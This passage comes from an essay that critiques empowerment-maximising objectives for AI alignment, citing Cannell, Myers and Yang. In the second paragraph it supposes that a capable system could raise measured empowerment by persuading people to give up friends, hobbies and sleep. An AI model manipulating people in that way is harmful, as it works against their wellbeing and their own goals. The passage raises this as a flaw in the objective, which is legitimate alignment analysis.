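But people gather options in order to use them. Someone who wants a house stops saving when they can buy one, even though buying it closes off alternatives. A system that maximises that person's options would never stop saving. The couple who want a child in Myers and colleagues' example face the same problem. The longer the system's horizon, the more it would resist any permanent commitment, just as an agent with a very long horizon would refuse to put cream in its coffee.

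A capable system could also increase people's empowerment by changing the people. Someone who gave up their friends, hobbies and sleep to acquire skills and money might have more options by any of these measures, and a system that persuaded them to do so would score well. Cannell's argument works best if people's long-term goals stay fixed while the system helps, but the objective doesn't ensure that they do.

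"Humanity" has no single set of actions, so the system also needs a rule for combining the conflicting options of billions of people. A simple sum already had drawbacks with Yang and colleagues' two people in a corridor. To write a rule that protects the weakest, designers would have to decide how much everyone else may lose for their sake. The proposal was supposed to let designers avoid such questions about values.
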